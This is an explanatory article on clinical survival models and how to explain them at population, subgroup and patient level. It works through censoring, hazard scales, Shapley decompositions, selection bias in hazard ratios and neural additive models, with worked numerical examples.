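# Explaining Clinical Survival Models at Population, Subgroup and Patient Level

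## Survival data, hazards and three levels of explanation

Survival analysis is the statistical study of the time until an event. In medicine the event is often death, but it can also be a relapse, a hospital readmission or an episode of acute kidney injury. A clinical survival model estimates the chance that a patient will still be free of the event a week, a month or a year later. It bases this estimate on covariates, which are recorded characteristics such as age, heart rate and whether the patient has cancer. For decades most survival models were simple enough for a doctor to read the effect of each covariate from a short table. Many newer models consist of neural networks or hundreds of decision trees. They often predict better but lack such a table, so a clinician who wants to know why one patient's outlook is so poor needs further explanation.

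### Censoring

Suppose a study follows four patients for 180 days. Ann dies on day 20 and Ben on day 90. Carla moves to another city on day 60, and the investigators lose touch with her. David is still alive when the study closes. The investigators know when Ann and Ben died, but they know only that Carla lived longer than 60 days and David longer than 180. Carla and David are censored, which means that the event, in this case death, had not happened when their follow-up ended.

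Estimated survival at 180 days is one in three if Carla is left out and two in four if she is counted as a survivor. The usual remedy, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, counts each patient for as long as they were observed. On day 20, one of the four patients under observation dies, so three quarters survive that day. By day 90, Carla is no longer under observation, and one of the remaining two patients, Ben and David, dies that day, so half survive it. The estimated survival at 180 days is therefore 3/4 × 1/2, or 37.5%.

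This works only if Carla's prospects after day 60 resembled those of the patients who stayed. *Position* (Lillelund, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes three cases. Censoring may have nothing to do with health. It may depend on something in the records, such as tumour grade, which can affect both survival and dropping out. The comparison is then still sound as long as patients who leave fare like patients of the same grade who stay. Or censoring may depend on something nobody recorded, as it would if Carla had left for a hospice, and then the comparison can fail. It is generally impossible to tell from the data which case applies, and the share of censored patients can be large. *Position* cites a 23-year prostate cancer study in which 68 to 80% of the men were censored.

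### Hazard, cumulative hazard and survival

Write T for the time of the event and x for a patient's covariates. The hazard is the rate at which the event happens at time t among patients who have not yet had it:

h(t | x) = limit, as Δt shrinks to zero, of P(t ≤ T < t + Δt | T ≥ t, x) / Δt

A hazard of 0.01 per day means that, of 1,000 such patients alive this morning, about 10 will die by tomorrow morning. It is a rate and not a probability, so it can exceed 1 when the unit of time is long. Adding it up over time gives the cumulative hazard, and the cumulative hazard gives the survival function, the probability of remaining free of the event beyond t:

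H(t | x) = ∫₀ᵗ h(u | x) du

S(t | x) = P(T > t | x) = exp(−H(t | x))

The exponential comes from multiplying the chances of surviving many short intervals. At a constant hazard of 0.01 per day, a patient survives each day with probability of about 0.99, and so survives 100 days with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The formula gives the same answer, since H is 1 after 100 days and exp(−1) is about 0.37. The hazard can also be calculated from S, because it is the rate at which −log S rises, so a model that provides one function also determines the other.

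The hazard and survival functions also let a model learn from censored patients. *Time-to-Event Prediction with Neural Networks and Cox Regression* (Kvamme, Borgan and Scheel, 2019) gives each patient's contribution to the likelihood, the quantity that fitting tries to maximize. A patient who dies at time t contributes h(t | x) × S(t | x), while a patient censored at t contributes only S(t | x). Carla's 60 days therefore count only as evidence that she survived 60 days.

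### The Cox model and its flexible successors

The most widely used survival model is the one that the statistician David Cox proposed in 1972:

h(t | x) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ)

The baseline hazard h₀(t) is common to all patients and can take any shape over time. Each coefficient β belongs to one covariate. If the coefficient for cancer is 0.69, the hazard ratio is exp(0.69), or about 2, so a patient with cancer has twice the hazard of an otherwise identical patient without it. The baseline cancels when one patient's hazard is divided by another's, so the ratio is the same on day 3 as on day 300. This is the proportional hazards assumption. It also makes fitting easy, because the coefficients can be estimated without knowing h₀(t). At each death, the method compares the patient who died with everyone still under observation, which yields the coefficients, and a second step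 then estimates the baseline.

The price is rigidity. Each covariate acts in a straight line on the logarithm of the hazard, it acts alone unless the modeller adds a term for a combination, and its effect never changes with time. Five models that relax some or all of this turn up again and again in research on explanation:

- Random survival forests, which Ishwaran, Kogalur and colleagues (2008), in *Random survival forests*, introduced, grow many decision trees that sort patients into groups, and average the cumulative hazards of the groups into which a new patient falls.
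- DeepSurv puts a neural network in place of the Cox model's weighted sum but keeps hazard ratios constant over time.
- Cox-Time, from Kvamme and colleagues, gives the network time as an extra input, so that hazard ratios can change.
- DeepHit, from Lee, Zame and colleagues (2018), in *DeepHit*, cuts follow-up into intervals and has a network assign a probability of the event to each one.
- Deep Hazard Analysis, from Ketenci, Bhave and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Flexible Survival Densities with Importance Sampling*, has a network output the hazard itself at any time, and approximates the cumulative hazard by averaging the hazard at randomly drawn times.

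### Three levels of explanation

*ADHAM* (Ketenci, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a survival model of that name, divides explanations of clinical risk into three levels. A population-level explanation shows how one covariate relates to predicted risk across the whole cohort, usually as a curve. For example, it can show whether predicted risk is as high for a low body temperature as for a fever. A subgroup-level explanation shows which covariates drive predicted risk in a group of similar patients, such as those who arrive with a racing heart and few white blood cells. A patient-level explanation shows how much each covariate contributes to one person's risk over time. A doctor could use it to see whether a patient's risk is high this week because of her blood pressure, or over the coming year because of her cancer.

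An answer at one level may not hold at another. For example, age may have the steepest curve in the cohort and still matter little for a young patient whose blood pressure has collapsed.

Such explanations can come from the model's own parts or from a separate calculation after training. In a Cox model, a reader can inspect the same coefficients that produce the prediction. Additive neural models extend this idea by learning a separate curve for each covariate and adding the curves up. For a forest or an ordinary neural network, researchers rely on post-hoc explanations, which they compute after training by querying the model or its gradients. The best-known example is Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the covariates. Because a post-hoc explanation is a second calculation, it can misdescribe the model. Readable parts avoid this risk but can still mislead. If two covariates rise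 and fall together, an additive model can often move credit from one to the other while its predictions barely change.

### Why a curve is harder to explain than a yes or no

An explanation of a survival model has to account for a whole curve for each patient, rather than a single number such as the probability of dying in hospital, and a covariate can raise some parts of that curve and lower others. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis*, Langbein, Krzyziński and colleagues (2025) simulated 3,000 patients over five years with a treatment that protected them at first and harmed them later, as an effective but very invasive therapy might. They fitted a Cox model and a random survival forest to the data. Only the forest reproduced the reversal, because the Cox model has a single hazard ratio for the treatment, which blends the early benefit with the later harm.

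The effect of a constant hazard ratio on survival probability changes over time. In a Cox model, a hazard ratio of 2 squares the baseline survival probability. When baseline survival is 95%, a patient with double the hazard has about 90% survival, a gap of about 5 points. The gap grows to 25 points when baseline survival reaches 50%, then shrinks back to about 5 points when it reaches 5%. Langbein, Koenen and Wright (2025), in *Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models*, conclude more generally that contributions to survival or cumulative hazard need computing at each time point, even under proportional hazards.

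The choice of scale also matters. Covariate contributions in a Cox model add up on the log-hazard scale. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) proves that a Cox model with no interactions between covariates on that scale does have them when the explanation concerns the hazard or the survival probability. No one can directly check the predicted survival curve for a single patient, because each patient has only one event time, or only a lower limit for it.

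### Scoring a model: the C-index and the Brier score

Researchers judge survival models mostly by the C-index, the share of comparable patient pairs that the model ranks in the right order of risk. A pair is comparable when the data show who had the event first. Among the four patients above, Ann died before anyone else's observation ended, so she forms a comparable pair with each of the others. Ben and David also form one, but Ben and Carla do not, because Carla might have died before or after day 90. Carla and David do not either. A model that ranks the risks Ann, David, Ben, Carla, from highest to lowest, gets three of the four comparable pairs right and scores 0.75. Random ranking scores 0.5 on average. Versions of the C-index differ in how they treat censoring and changing risk, and *The C-index illusion* (da Silva and Alvares, 2026) cites evidence that the choice of version can change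 which model looks better.

The C-index depends only on how a model ranks patients, so a model that predicts every survival time at twice its true length still ranks them perfectly, as Lillelund and colleagues point out. They reviewed 92 survival papers from 2023 to 2025 and judged that about 72% used measures that did not fit their stated aims, often without stating any assumption about censoring.

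The Brier score measures how accurate the predicted probabilities are. At a chosen time t, it is the mean squared difference between each patient's predicted survival probability and their actual outcome, coded 1 if they are still free of the event and 0 if they have had it. Lower is better. If 100 patients each have a predicted 70% chance of surviving the year and only 50 survive, the score is 0.5 × 0.3² + 0.5 × 0.7², or 0.29. Predicting 50% for everyone would have scored 0.25. Patients censored before t drop out of the sum, and the others receive extra weight to compensate, which again assumes that the patients who left resembled those who stayed. Averaging the score over a span of time gives the integrated Brier score.

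The two measures can rank the same model very differently. When Kvamme and colleagues compared seven models on data from seriously ill hospital patients, DeepHit had the highest C-index, 0.642, and the worst integrated Brier score, 0.223. Cox-Time scored 0.629 and 0.212. The researchers attribute DeepHit's result to having tuned it for ranking, which its training objective allows at the expense of accurate probabilities. This matters for patient-level explanations because they divide up a predicted hazard or probability, and a high C-index is no evidence that the predicted value is right.

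### The SUPPORT dataset

Those patients came from SUPPORT, the Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatments, a standard test set for survival models. In *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model*, Knaus, Harrell and colleagues (1995) aimed to estimate survival over 180 days for seriously ill hospitalised adults and to compare the estimates with physicians'. According to *Two-sided conformalized survival analysis* (2024), the investigators followed patients for six months, then matched those not known to have died against the National Death Index to find deaths through 1997.

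The commonly used version of the SUPPORT dataset comes from *DeepSurv* (2016). It starts from 9,105 patients and keeps 14 covariates that almost all of them have: age, sex, race, number of other illnesses, diabetes, dementia, cancer, mean arterial blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature, white blood cell count, sodium and creatinine. Dropping patients with missing values leaves 8,873. For this version, the ADHAM study by Ketenci and colleagues reports a median follow-up of 231 days and a censoring rate of 31.9%. It lists 23 covariates, probably because its data preparation splits categories such as race into several columns.

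The 231 days are typical of neither the patients who died nor those who did not. *SODEN* (2020) reports a median time to death of 0.16 years, or about 58 days, and a median observation time of 2.51 years for censored patients. Because most of the patients died, half of them within two months, a covariate that matters in the first weeks can dominate the data, even if another matters more for those who survive that period.

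### Three questions to ask of an explanation

An explanation may correctly describe how a model reaches its predictions, or show what holds in the patients the data describe, without doing both. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) give an example in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* Using a US health survey of 25,535 people, they trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. One way of computing Shapley values gave body mass index no credit, which is correct as a description of the model. The other gave it some credit because it is correlated with covariates the model did use. An engineer checking the model for faults would want the first result, while a researcher looking for risk factors might prefer the second.

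An explanation can describe patients accurately without showing what causes their outcomes. Ketenci and colleagues warn that the associations in their ADHAM model are not causal, so a curve on which patients with a normal temperature live longer does not show that correcting a patient's temperature would save lives.

The case for explaining survival models usually starts from trust. According to the same paper, clinicians are unlikely to act on a prediction without understanding how the model arrived at it. But a plausible chart can also lead a doctor to trust a wrong prediction. Testing whether explanations improve decisions requires studies that compare the decisions clinicians make with and without them.

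## What theory says about splitting risk into contributions

A statement such as "diabetes adds 0.075 to this patient's yearly hazard" requires a baseline and a rule for cases where diabetes interacts with another factor. Functional decomposition provides both by writing a prediction as an average plus a series of corrections. In their 2026 paper on interactions in survival models, Langbein and colleagues trace several standard explanation methods, including Shapley values, back to functional decomposition.

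### Average, main effects and interactions

Let F(x) be a model's prediction for a patient with covariates x. The decomposition is

F(x) = f∅ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + …

The first term, f∅, is the average prediction over all patients. The main effect fⱼ is the prediction with covariate j held at this patient's value and averaged over the other covariates, minus f∅. The interaction fⱼₖ is the prediction with both j and k held and averaged over the rest, minus f∅ and the two main effects. Terms for three or more covariates follow the same pattern. Once every covariate is held, there is nothing left to average, so the terms add up exactly to the patient's own prediction.

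With ten covariates, a full decomposition of risk has 1,024 terms, which is too many to present. Shapley values reduce these to one number per covariate, the sum of its main effect and an equal share of each interaction that includes it.

### One patient on three scales

Suppose that half the patients in a cohort have diabetes and half have heart failure, and that the two conditions occur independently. Each condition doubles the hazard of death, which is 0.1 a year with neither, 0.2 with one and 0.4 with both. One patient, Eva, has both conditions.

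On the log-hazard scale, the four equally common combinations of diabetes and heart failure have values of −2.3026, −1.6094, −1.6094 and −0.9163, which average −1.6094. Patients with diabetes average −1.2629, so the main effect of diabetes is 0.3466, and the main effect of heart failure is the same. Adding both effects to the overall average gives −0.9163, which is Eva's log-hazard, so the interaction is zero.

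On the hazard scale, the average is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4) / 4, or 0.225. Patients with diabetes average 0.3, so the main effect of diabetes is 0.075, and heart failure again has the same main effect. The average plus the two main effects is 0.375. Eva's hazard is 0.4, so the interaction is 0.025. Her Shapley values would be 0.0875 for each condition, which includes half the interaction without showing it separately.

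On the survival scale, the probability of living beyond t years is exp(−hazard × t). At one year the four survival probabilities are 0.9048, 0.8187, 0.8187 and 0.6703, with an average of 0.8031. Patients with diabetes average 0.7445, so the main effect of diabetes is −0.0586. Adding two effects of this size to the overall average gives 0.6859. Eva's survival probability is 0.6703, so the interaction is −0.0156. The same steps at five and ten years give the rest of the table.

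| Years | Neither | One condition | Both | Average | Main effect of diabetes | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.905 | 0.819 | 0.670 | 0.803 | −0.059 | −0.016 |
| 5 | 0.607 | 0.368 | 0.135 | 0.369 | −0.118 | +0.002 |
| 10 | 0.368 | 0.135 | 0.018 | 0.164 | −0.087 | +0.029 |

Diabetes doubles the hazard throughout these ten years, yet its contribution to survival doubles between years one and five and then shrinks. As with any constant hazard ratio, the survival gap widens as deaths accumulate, then narrows as fewer patients survive in either group. Here it peaks after about four and a half years. The interaction also changes sign. Early on, the two conditions together reduce survival by more than the sum of their separate effects, because they multiply the hazard to 0.4, while adding their effects would give 0.3. Later, either condition alone has already removed most of the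 chance of survival, so the other lowers it only slightly further. A doctor who saw only the main-effect curve might conclude that diabetes matters most around year five, although its effect on the hazard is constant.

The hazard scale can mislead in a similar way. If the baseline hazard fell from 0.1 to 0.05 after the first year, the contribution of diabetes would fall from 0.075 to 0.0375 and the interaction from 0.025 to 0.0125, even though the hazard ratio stayed at 2. The log-hazard contribution would stay at 0.3466, because changing the baseline hazard changes only the average log-hazard.

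### The survival version of the decomposition

Langbein and colleagues call their version survival functional decomposition (SurvFD). It lets every term depend on time and separates the terms that change over time from those that do not. They assume that log h(t | x) = log h₀(t) + G(t | x), where G is a sum of main effects and interactions, some constant over time and others not. They then examine whether the decomposition assigns time dependence to the same terms as G.

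On the log-hazard scale with independent covariates, it does so if G contains only main effects, of any shape, or if G is linear with interactions that are plain products such as x₁x₂. The proof for products uses covariates centered at their means. Centering matters because if x₂ averaged 1, the product x₁x₂t would leave a term x₁t in the main effect of x₁.

Outside these cases, change over time can leak from an interaction into the main effects below it. Langbein and colleagues give an example with three independent covariates, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1:

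G(t | x) = x₁² + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂²t

Time enters only through the interaction of x₁ and x₂. We find the main effect of x₁ by averaging over x₂ and x₃. Both average zero, but x₂² averages 1, so the interaction contributes x₁t and the main effect becomes x₁² + x₁t − 1. For a patient with x₁ = 1 this equals t, which grows without limit, although the term x₁² in G is constant. Time dependence in an interaction can pass to lower-order effects but not to higher-order ones, so an interaction of x₁, x₂ and a further covariate stays constant over time if it was constant in G.

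On the hazard and survival scales, change over time can spread both ways. If G is x₃ plus a time-varying multiple of x₁x₂, the hazard multiplies exp(x₃) by a time-varying quantity. A three-way interaction appears that G does not contain, and it varies with time. For a plain Cox model with independent covariates, the interaction that appears on the hazard scale is

fⱼₖ = h₀(t) × K × (exp(βⱼxⱼ) − average of exp(βⱼXⱼ)) × (exp(βₖxₖ) − average of exp(βₖXₖ))

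where K is the product of the average multipliers of all the other covariates. In Eva's case there are no others, so K is 1, and the formula gives 0.1 × (2 − 1.5) × (2 − 1.5), or 0.025, as before. If the model also included a third independent condition that half the patients had and that doubled the hazard, K would be 1.5 and the interaction of diabetes with heart failure would rise to 0.0375. An interaction on the hazard scale can therefore be real arithmetic without telling a doctor anything about how two diseases affect each other.

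These results favour using the log-hazard to find out how a model combines its covariates. But a log-hazard of −0.92 means little to a clinician or patient, and Langbein and colleagues accept that the hazard and survival scales are the clinically relevant ones. They advise showing pairwise interactions alongside main effects and provide an estimator for this, called SurvSHAP-IQ. They checked the theorems on ten simulated scenarios. The theorems cover only models in which covariates multiply a baseline hazard, but the same kind of scale dependence appeared in a DeepHit model, which does not make that assumption.

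### Which patients to average over

When covariates are related, "average over everything else" is ambiguous. A marginal reference averages the other covariates over the whole cohort, whatever the value of the held covariate. A conditional reference averages them only over patients who share that value. The two give the same result when covariates are independent, as diabetes and heart failure are here.

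Suppose the model also includes a covariate with no effect on risk, whether the patient has a glucose meter at home. Suppose too that 90% of patients with diabetes have one and 10% of the others do, and that the model rightly ignores it. Under the marginal reference, holding the meter at "yes" changes no prediction, so its contribution is zero. The conditional reference averages over meter owners, 90% of whom have diabetes. Their average hazard is 0.1 × 1.9 × 1.5, or 0.285, against 0.225 for the cohort. The meter therefore gets a main effect of 0.06, nearly as large as the 0.075 for diabetes. For a patient who has both, an interaction of −0.06 between meter and diabetes cancels the meter's main effect, so the contributions still sum to the correct total. But a display limited to main effects would omit the interaction, and conditional Shapley values would divide it between the two covariates.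 If Eva owns a meter, her conditional Shapley values are 0.033 for the meter, 0.051 for diabetes and 0.091 for heart failure. Under the marginal reference they are zero, 0.0875 and 0.0875.

Langbein and colleagues prove the general result for the log-hazard. If a covariate has no effect in G but depends on one whose effect changes over time, its marginal contribution is always zero and its conditional contribution is not. They also simulated three covariates, where x₁ had an effect that changed over time, x₃ had no effect, and the correlation between the two was 0.9. The marginal version gave x₃ no effect, while the conditional version gave it one that changed over time and added interactions involving all three covariates.

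The marginal answer is "true to the model" and the conditional answer is "true to the data", phrases taken from the title of the 2020 study of body mass index. Only the marginal answer can show whether the model used the meter, but it averages over combinations of covariates that may be rare or impossible, such as a very low blood pressure in a patient whose other readings are all normal. It also reflects any flaws in the model. If the model had learned to rely on the meter instead of the diagnosis, a marginal explanation would correctly credit the meter.

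### Selection among survivors

Unlike the glucose meter, some covariates were never recorded. They cause a different difficulty, which arises because the hazard is defined as a rate among patients who have not yet had the event.

Suppose that half the patients in a randomised trial have a hazard of 0.4 a year and half have 0.1, and that no one can tell which are which. Treatment halves every patient's hazard throughout the trial. At the start, the average hazard is 0.25 without treatment and 0.125 with it, a ratio of 0.50. After five years, about 68 of every 500 untreated high-risk patients are still alive, along with 303 of every 500 at low risk. Among treated patients, the figures are 184 and 389. High-risk patients now make up 18% of the untreated survivors and 32% of the treated ones, because treatment has kept more of them alive. The average hazard is now 0.155 in the untreated group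 and 0.098 in the treated group, so the ratio has risen to 0.63 even though treatment still halves every patient's hazard.

Bifenzi and Jacqmin-Gadda (2026), in *Built-in Selection Bias in Proportional Hazards Models with Omitted Covariates*, give the general formula. Let U be the unrecorded part of a patient's log-hazard and exp(β) the treatment's true hazard ratio. The ratio between the groups at time t is

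HR(t) = exp(β) × (average of exp(U) among treated survivors) / (average of exp(U) among untreated survivors)

In the example, exp(U) is 4 for high-risk patients and 1 for the others. At five years it averages 1.96 among treated survivors and 1.55 among untreated ones, so the hazard ratio between the groups has drifted from 0.5 to 0.5 × 1.96 / 1.55 = 0.63. Randomisation makes the two averages equal only at the start. After that, survival depends on both the treatment and U, so the two become associated among survivors. The ratio does not drift if either U or the treatment has no effect on the hazard, so this kind of selection cannot make an inert drug look active.

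The hazard ratio's long-run value depends on the distribution of U. In the example, the ratio reaches 0.68 at ten years, then falls back towards 0.50 as the last high-risk patients die, and is 0.57 at twenty years. If exp(U) instead follows a gamma distribution, a smooth spread often used for unrecorded risk, the ratio approaches 1. *Subtleties in the interpretation of hazard ratios*, a 2018 note, discusses what a doctor can learn from a hazard ratio that becomes 1 after some time. The gamma case shows that such a ratio does not establish that the treatment has stopped working.

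### How much does selection matter?

The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán brought the problem to wide attention in 2010 with a commentary called "The Hazards of Hazard Ratios". In a randomised trial of hormone therapy in about 16,600 women, the hazard ratio for coronary heart disease was 1.81 in the first year and about 0.70 after six years. Hernán argued that the ratio could fall below 1 even if the therapy never protected the heart. If the therapy brings on early heart disease in the most susceptible women, the treated women who remain at risk are, on average, less susceptible than the untreated women who remain.

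Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies*, tested whether selection alone could have produced this decline. They simulated trials with the same size and 335 events as the real one, a constant true hazard ratio of 1.81, and a hidden factor that multiplied the hazard by 25. Only one of 6,000 simulated trials had an overall ratio as low as the real trial's 1.24, and none had a final-period ratio as low as its 0.70. In the most extreme version, with a continuous and highly skewed hidden factor, 9.6% of trials had an overall ratio as low as 1.24. Some of the decline probably came from the 42% of women who stopped taking the therapy. But women who kept taking it had an overall ratio of 1.50, well below 1.81, so the researchers suspect that the therapy's effect did change. The real trial's final-period ratio of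 0.70 was also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.42 to 1.14.

This is good evidence about that trial, in which only 2% of the women had an event, but selection depends on deaths, and most patients in the SUPPORT data died. In separate simulations not modelled on the hormone trial, Abrahamowicz and colleagues gave half of 4,000 patients a hidden factor that multiplied the hazard by 10. When about 80% of patients had an event, the treatment's overall log hazard ratio was about 40% too small, and the estimate for year four was about 73% too small. Rarer events or a weaker hidden factor gave much smaller errors. Bifenzi and Jacqmin-Gadda sound more worried, but their numbers are similar. With events in about half the patients and a normally distributed hidden factor that multiplied the hazard by 2.7 per standard deviation, the 95% confidence interval for the treatment effect contained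 the true value only 59% of the time. The corresponding error is roughly a quarter of the log hazard ratio, and Abrahamowicz and colleagues found 23 to 29% in comparable settings. The two teams differ mainly over whether hidden factors this strong are common.

Abrahamowicz and colleagues also cite the immunotherapy nivolumab, whose benefit in a lung cancer trial appeared only after about six months. They argue that selection cannot explain a growing benefit, since it moves the hazard ratio towards 1. That holds if the treatment works equally well in everyone. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* (Dumas and Stensrud, 2025) constructs a breast cancer trial in which the drug helps only half the patients. Their hazard is 0.05, and treatment halves it. The other half have more aggressive tumours, with a hazard of 0.1 whether treated or not. The combined hazard ratio starts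 at 0.83 and falls to about 0.78 by the fifth year, because the patients who cannot benefit die sooner. Selection can therefore also produce a growing benefit if response to the treatment varies.

Statisticians still disagree about whether to call this selection bias. *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized using structural causal models* (Post, van den Heuvel and Putter, 2024) argues that the hazard ratio lacks a useful causal interpretation, while *On Defense of the Hazard Ratio* (Ying and Xu, 2023) claims to prove that there is no selection bias and that a causal reading is safe. Much of the dispute seems to be about what the ratio is supposed to estimate. The figure of 0.63 correctly compares the two randomised groups at five years, so in that sense it is unbiased. It is wrong only as a measure of the treatment's effect on the patients still alive, because the treatment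 halves their hazard.

### Reading a hazard curve over time

The same drift can affect any covariate that influences survival, and a flexible model will learn it. Suppose a model's only input is whether a patient in the first example received treatment, and half the patients did. On the log-hazard scale, treatment contributes −0.347 for a treated patient at the start and −0.228 at five years. The explanation accurately describes the model, and the model fits the data, but the drug does not wear off. If the model also had the unrecorded covariate, treatment's contribution would stay constant. Whether an effect counts as changing over time can therefore depend on which other covariates the hospital recorded.

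A shrinking contribution may also reflect real biology. Abrahamowicz and colleagues analysed 107,954 people with head and neck cancer and found that distant spread at diagnosis, compared with a localised tumour, had a hazard ratio of about 8 in the first year and 2 six years later. They attribute this to recurrence mostly happening within five years, which makes the original stage matter less for patients who survive that long. This is plausible, but selection would also lower the ratio. They argue that one hidden factor cannot explain both this change and the change in the effect of age, because the two follow different patterns. That argument is weaker than it looks, because the amount of drift depends on the covariate's own effect as well as on the hidden factor.

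Switching to the log-hazard removes changes that come only from the baseline. Simulating data with a constant effect and a strong hidden factor shows how far selection alone can bend the curve. When Abrahamowicz and colleagues did this for a study of 41,146 kidney patients, a test for a changing effect was positive in 8.7% of simulated datasets with a constant effect and in all of those with a truly changing one. About one patient in ten died in that study, so the test might distinguish the two cases less well in a sicker cohort.

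The survival scale avoids selection because survival probabilities describe everyone who started, not only those who are left. In the example of the hidden high-risk half, treatment raises five-year survival from 37% to 57%. This 20-point gain is the average of the gains in the two halves, 23 and 17 points. Dumas and Stensrud recommend differences in survival probability for this reason. But on this scale a constant effect produces a curve that rises and falls, as Eva's table shows, so a chart of contributions over time will be affected either by selection or by this rise and fall.

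The comparison group can mislead too. SurvFD's average at year five covers the whole cohort, including patients who would probably have died by then. In Eva's cohort, the whole-cohort average hazard stays at 0.225, while the average among patients still alive falls to 0.177. A patient with diabetes alone has a hazard of 0.2, so a chart on the hazard scale would show him as safer than average at year five, although his hazard is above the average among patients still alive.

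### Why contributions are not causal effects

Functional decomposition changes an input to a model and averages the model's output, so at best it shows how predictions depend on that input. It does not show a causal effect, which is the difference that changing something about the patient would make.

A glucose meter shows how a covariate's contribution can differ from the effect of changing it. If the hospital records meters but not diabetes, a well-fitted model predicts a hazard at the start of follow-up of 0.285 for patients with a meter and 0.165 for those without. The meter contributes 0.06 under either reference distribution. Although the model is accurate and the arithmetic is right, taking the meter away would not lower anyone's risk, because the meter is a proxy for diabetes. Many clinical covariates may be similar proxies, since a blood test often reflects how ill a patient is.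 Decomposition also holds the other covariates fixed or averages over them, whereas a real intervention changes several at once. For example, a drug that raises blood pressure may also change heart rate and kidney function.

In a randomised trial, treatment does not stand in for other factors that affect survival, but the other covariates in the model still can. Even so, the treatment's contribution to the hazard in year five can differ from its effect on a patient in that year, because the patients who survive that long are a selected group.

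It is most tempting to read an explanation causally when it takes the form of advice. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to a patient's covariates that would move the model's prediction to a chosen value. Kovalev and colleagues, who adapted the method to survival models, illustrated it with a patient whose treatment was said to have failed because the dose was one tablet, when three would have lengthened the predicted time by the required amount. In their 2025 review, Langbein and colleagues call the validity of this causal conclusion "highly questionable". The model learned how patients on three tablets fared, but doctors may have had reasons for giving them three, so their outcomes may not show what that dose would have done for this patient.

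## Additive survival models and their covariate curves

An additive survival model replaces each of the Cox model's straight lines with a curve learned from the data:

h(t | x) = h₀(t) × exp(f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ))

Statisticians have fitted such curves since the 1980s, at first with splines, which are short polynomial pieces joined smoothly. *CoxNAM* (Xu and Guo, 2023) uses a neural additive model (NAM), in which each curve is a small neural network that takes one covariate and returns one number.

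A curve can assign a higher risk to both fever and hypothermia than to a normal temperature, which a straight line cannot do. Suppose the learned temperature curve is 0.6 at 34 °C, −0.1 at 37 °C and 0.4 at 39.5 °C. A patient at 39.5 °C then has exp(0.5), or about 1.65, times the hazard of an otherwise identical patient at 37 °C. This ratio is the same for every patient because the temperature network receives no other covariate.

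The curves therefore explain the model at the population level and fully determine its relative risks. Anyone with the plots could work out one patient's hazard relative to another's by hand. Once centered, the curves are the main effects from the last section, on the log-hazard scale and under the marginal reference. Because the model has no interactions on that scale, the centered curves' values at a patient's covariates are also that patient's Shapley values.

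### Curves that change with time

CoxNAM keeps hazard ratios constant over time. Peroni, Kurban and colleagues (2022), in *Extending the Neural Additive Model for Survival Analysis with EHR Data*, lift this restriction by giving each network the time as a second input. They call the result TimeNAM:

h(t | x) = h₀(t) × exp(f₁(x₁, t) + … + fₚ(xₚ, t))

Each curve becomes a surface, which a reader can slice at day 30 or day 365 to see the covariate's effect at that time. TimeNA2M adds a network for each of a few chosen covariate pairs, so the exponent also contains terms fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ), which do not depend on time. The researchers allowed at most five pairs per dataset. An algorithm chose the pairs for the public datasets, and clinicians chose them for a Korean stomach cancer dataset.

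The C-indices are averaged over five test splits and include results for NAM, which has only single curves, and NA2M, which has curves and pairs but no time input. XGBoost is built from many decision trees.

| Model | SUPPORT | Breast cancer (METABRIC) | Stomach cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox | 0.570 | 0.635 | 0.763 |
| NAM | 0.605 | 0.641 | 0.734 |
| NA2M | 0.608 | 0.644 | 0.743 |
| TimeNAM | 0.620 | 0.668 | 0.762 |
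| TimeNA2M | 0.622 | 0.661 | 0.766 |
| DeepSurv | 0.610 | 0.650 | 0.763 |
| XGBoost | 0.620 | 0.647 | 0.765 |

On SUPPORT, replacing straight lines with curves gains 3.5 points, and letting the curves change with time gains about 1.5 more. On the stomach cancer dataset, both TimeNA2M and the plain Cox model match the black-box models, so the TimeNA2M result that Peroni and colleagues emphasise is less impressive than it looks. Only 248 of the almost 60,000 people in that dataset had cancer, which leaves little information for fitting surfaces. The researchers scored the models only by the C-index.

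### Training the curves

Peroni and colleagues train all the networks together. One step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of 256 patients.
2. For each patient in the batch who died, take everyone in the batch who was still under observation on that day. Pass their covariates through the networks, with the day as second input in TimeNAM, and add the outputs to get a score g for each person.
3. Compute the loss for that death, log Σ exp(gⱼ − gᵢ), where i is the patient who died and j runs over everyone still under observation, including i. Average over the deaths.
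4. Add a penalty on the squared outputs of the networks, which pulls the curves towards zero, and a penalty on large network weights.
5. Calculate how each weight affects the total, and adjust all the weights slightly to reduce it.

Suppose the four patients from the first section have scores of 1.0 for Ann, 0.2 for Ben, 0 for Carla and −0.5 for David. When Ann dies on day 20, all four are under observation, and her loss is log(1 + e^−0.8 + e^−1.0 + e^−1.5), or 0.71. When Ben dies on day 90, Carla is no longer under observation, so he is compared only with David, and his loss is log(1 + e^−0.7), or 0.40. The total is 1.12. If all four had equal scores, the total would be log 4 + log 2, or 2.08, so training favours curves that give high scores to patients who die while others survive. In TimeNAM, the networks score Ben and David as of day 90, which is how the surfaces learn effects that change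 over time.

A batch contains only some of the patients at risk at each death, so this loss approximates the full Cox loss. The baseline hazard is estimated last, as in the Cox model.

### Centering and reading them

Adding 0.3 to the whole age curve and subtracting 0.3 from the whole temperature curve changes no prediction. Modellers therefore fix the curves' heights by subtracting each curve's average over the training patients and multiplying the baseline hazard by the exponential of the sum of those averages. Zero on a curve then represents that covariate's average contribution in the training cohort. A time-dependent surface needs this centring at every time point, because any function of time alone can move between the surface and the baseline hazard.

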